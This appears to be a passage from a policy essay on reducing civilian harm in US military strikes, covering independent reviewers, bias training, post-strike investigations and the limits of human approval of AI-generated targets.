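Nobody can say how many mistakes the programme prevented while it was running. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measure the plan's effects, but the Pentagon rejected the recommendation. The commanders' support is some evidence in the programme's favour, because they would have had to put up with any delays it caused. But their opinion does not show how often a reviewer stopped a strike on the wrong people.

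### How much does a second reviewer add?

Suppose a crew has misidentified a target, and two reviewers examine the case before the strike. Each misses 20 percent of such errors. If they judge independently, both miss the error 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

Reviewers who watch the same video after the same briefing will tend to miss the same errors. The correlation between their misses measures this tendency. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same errors. With a correlation of 0.5:

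chance that both miss = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 12 percent

The second reviewer now misses 60 percent of the errors that the first reviewer missed, instead of 20 percent, so three times as many errors get through.

| Reviewers | Errors that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One | 200 |
| Two with the same video and briefing | 120 |
| Three with the same video and briefing | 104 |
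| Two who judge independently, one of whom misses 40% | 80 |
| Two who judge independently and each miss 20% | 40 |

The figure for three reviewers assumes that something they share, such as a misleading briefing, leads them all to the same answer in half of all cases, and that they judge independently in the other half. On that assumption, at least 100 errors would get through no matter how many reviewers were added.

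All these numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often people who review drone video miss the same errors. But the comparison suggests that a commander gains more from adding a reviewer with different evidence than from adding another who watches the same video, and that this can be true even if the reviewer with different evidence misses twice as many errors.

#### Who should see what

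One reviewer could watch the video without knowing why the crew suspect the target. A second, without seeing the video, could check the location against maps, aid groups' movements and reports from people who know the area. A third could then compare their findings. In Kabul, the first reviewer might have seen men loading a car and had no particular reason to think of explosives.

Reviewers who aren't told about a reliable tip may dismiss a real threat. They could record a first judgement from the video alone, then read the intelligence and record a second. If the second differs, the commander can see that it depends on the intelligence.

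Having reviewers examine an image separately does little to prevent errors caused by the image itself. Ten people who separately view a boy who appears only 10 pixels tall may all take him for a man. Repeated approvals of a target entry have the same weakness if every reviewer relies on the same old image, as may have happened with the school in Minab.

Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, writes that "every input I had pointed in the same direction" before his soldiers fired at the wrong location. If his snipers and machine-gunners knew of the radio intercepts about an approaching enemy, that knowledge partly shaped their own reports. The agreement among the three sources would then be weaker evidence than if they had been independent.

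A reviewer also needs the commander's attention. If an independent second reviewer finds 80 percent of errors but the commander heeds only half of the objections, 12 percent of errors still get through, the same share as when two reviewers work from the same video and briefing. The screeners at Khod had this problem when their message about the vehicles reached only the crew. A red team therefore needs to be able to speak directly to the person who decides, and perhaps to delay a strike until that person has answered.

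Reviewers who judge more independently of each other will also stop more justified strikes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to 10 percent of real targets, and one objection is enough to stop a strike. Two independent reviewers would then block 19 percent of justified strikes, compared with 14.5 percent if their objections had a correlation of 0.5. A commander could reduce this loss by treating an objection as a reason to gather more evidence before deciding.

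### What training can do

Some of the training in the 2022 plan took place. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported that Joint Special Operations Command, which oversees many of the most sensitive US raids and strikes, developed its own course on cognitive bias and required it in mission rehearsals and before deployment. According to Turse, before the cuts the Center of Excellence gave basic training to 212 people from military commands, intelligence agencies and other departments. The Army's first new red team course lasted nearly six weeks. After the Army dropped this training, the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, began exploring alternatives with a research centre at the University at Albany.

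No one seems to have published a test of whether graduates of these courses misidentify fewer people. Attendance figures don't measure this, and neither does a quiz about bias, because an analyst may be able to define confirmation bias and still feel certain that the man on the screen has a rifle.

Experience may not correct this overconfidence either. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues found that experts could estimate failure rates far less precisely than they believed. Drone crews may also never learn who was in a car they followed. Trainers could provide such feedback using old recordings whose outcomes are known. Trainees would judge each recording, state how sure they were and then learn the answer. The recordings would need to include many innocent drivers, or trainees would learn to expect an attacker in every car.

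Staff also need common terms for how certain they are. The Joint Staff has written standard terms for confidence into military doctrine, but doctrine is only advice. The inspectors criticised the Joint Staff for not also setting the level of confidence required for positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked it only to standardise the terminology, and the plan's wording supports this. But without a required level, two commands can both report "high confidence" in a target while only one considers that enough to fire.

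### Learning from mistakes

The law judges a decision by the information available at the time, so a legal inquiry can end without establishing why that information was wrong. Krebs wants investigators to go on to study the difference between what the forces expected and what happened, even when the law protects the people involved.

The 2022 plan took a similar approach, modelled on the military's accident and safety investigations. People directly involved in a strike could not lead its assessment. Staff had to consider information from outside the military, decide whether civilian harm was "more likely than not", and record its causes.

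This work was incomplete even before the cuts. The inspectors found that few commands had practised with their new assessment teams and that the teams had no standard list of questions. Without a list, an investigator might not ask whether the analyst identified a weapon before or after the software labelled it. The answer would help distinguish automation bias from an independent mistake.

The database was supposed to bring the answers together and include data on operations with no known civilian harm. Those data might have shown how common mistakes were among all strikes. But user testing found serious problems that made the database unusable, and the Army then stopped the work.

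In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) proposes having independent boards investigate every failure involving AI, and writing reports after operations on where AI worked as well as where it failed. Neither proposal has been trialled. Reporting successes would be especially useful, since inquiries normally follow failures.

### When a check takes too long

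Checking a target can lead to deaths if the target is real and attacks before the check is finished. Suppose a crew has a 90 percent chance of being right about a suspected attacker, a ten-minute check would catch 80 percent of mistakes, and a mistaken strike would kill five civilians. The check would save 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4 civilian lives on average.

Suppose that the target, if an attacker, would kill 20 people, and that there is a 1 percent chance of the attack coming during those ten minutes. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.9 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.18 lives, and the check is worth making. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is 0.9 lives and it is better to fire. Firing becomes the better choice above about 2.2 percent.

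The crew have to estimate that chance themselves, and the same bias that makes a car look like a bomb can make the attack seem imminent. But many checks need not delay a strike. In Kabul and Uruzgan, a red team could have started work during the hours of surveillance.

When the plan came out, critics argued that it would burden planners with bureaucracy and fail in a large-scale war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Plan to Reduce Civilian Harm May Not Work in Future Conflicts*. Their argument is more convincing for a fast-moving battle against an armoured column, where most of the vehicles in view are real targets and the enemy is shooting back, than for a strike on a fixed building in a city. Hegseth saw the programme as at odds with "maximum lethality", but Central Command argued that it made US forces more lethal by improving their accuracy. A missile that hits the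 wrong house does not stop the intended target. The programme cost around $80 million a year before the cuts.

### What does a human in the loop guarantee?

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve its action before it takes place. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in the US House of Representatives, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), that examined whether such control was eroding. Witnesses warned that human approval might not ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon.

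One reason for the warning is Israel's use of Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members as targets in the early months of the Gaza war. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices despite evidence that up to 10 percent were wrong. If so, the officers' approval of each target did little to catch errors.

Large numbers of targets can produce the same result even when staff are conscientious. This table shows how long Central Command's civilian protection specialists would have had for each target if they had divided the 1,000 targets that US forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran among themselves over a 12-hour shift.

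| Specialists | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 1, the number left after the cuts | 43 seconds |
| 9, the minimum Central Command said it needed | 6.5 minutes |
| 16, the number before the cuts | 11.5 minutes |

These specialists did not have to approve every target, and planners could have checked many of the targets before the war. But 43 seconds is hardly enough to open a recent image, let alone compare it with an older one. If reviewers can't keep up, a commander can slow the strikes, add staff, or reserve thorough checks for the targets most likely to be mistakes, such as buildings where the evidence is old or civilians are nearby. Quickly approving every target may be worse than openly limiting the checks, because it leads others to believe that someone has examined each one.

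A person can stop a machine's mistake. In 1983 a computer system reported an American missile launch, but the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false and decided not to alert his superiors. Keating uses the case to show what people hope for from a human in the loop. Petrov was willing to disbelieve the system and had the authority to hold back the report. An officer who has a minute to decide, sees only the system's evidence and faces criticism for delay is much less likely to do the same.

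Ramos wants to keep people in charge despite his own mistake. He argues that soldiers can consider context and intent in ways a machine cannot, for example when judging whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb. But he thinks AI could have helped his platoon by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. His experience is better evidence that this kind of help would be useful than that human judgement is superior.

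Ramos also told his commander at once that the decision had been his. A human in the loop gives investigators someone to question, which matters even when that person's judgement is no better than the machine's. But it would be unfair to hold an officer responsible for approving a target if the officer lacked the time or information to refuse it. Mackiewicz proposes mandatory human verification of lethal actions. Officers could comply by signing without checking unless the rule specified which evidence they must examine and how many targets one person may approve in an hour.
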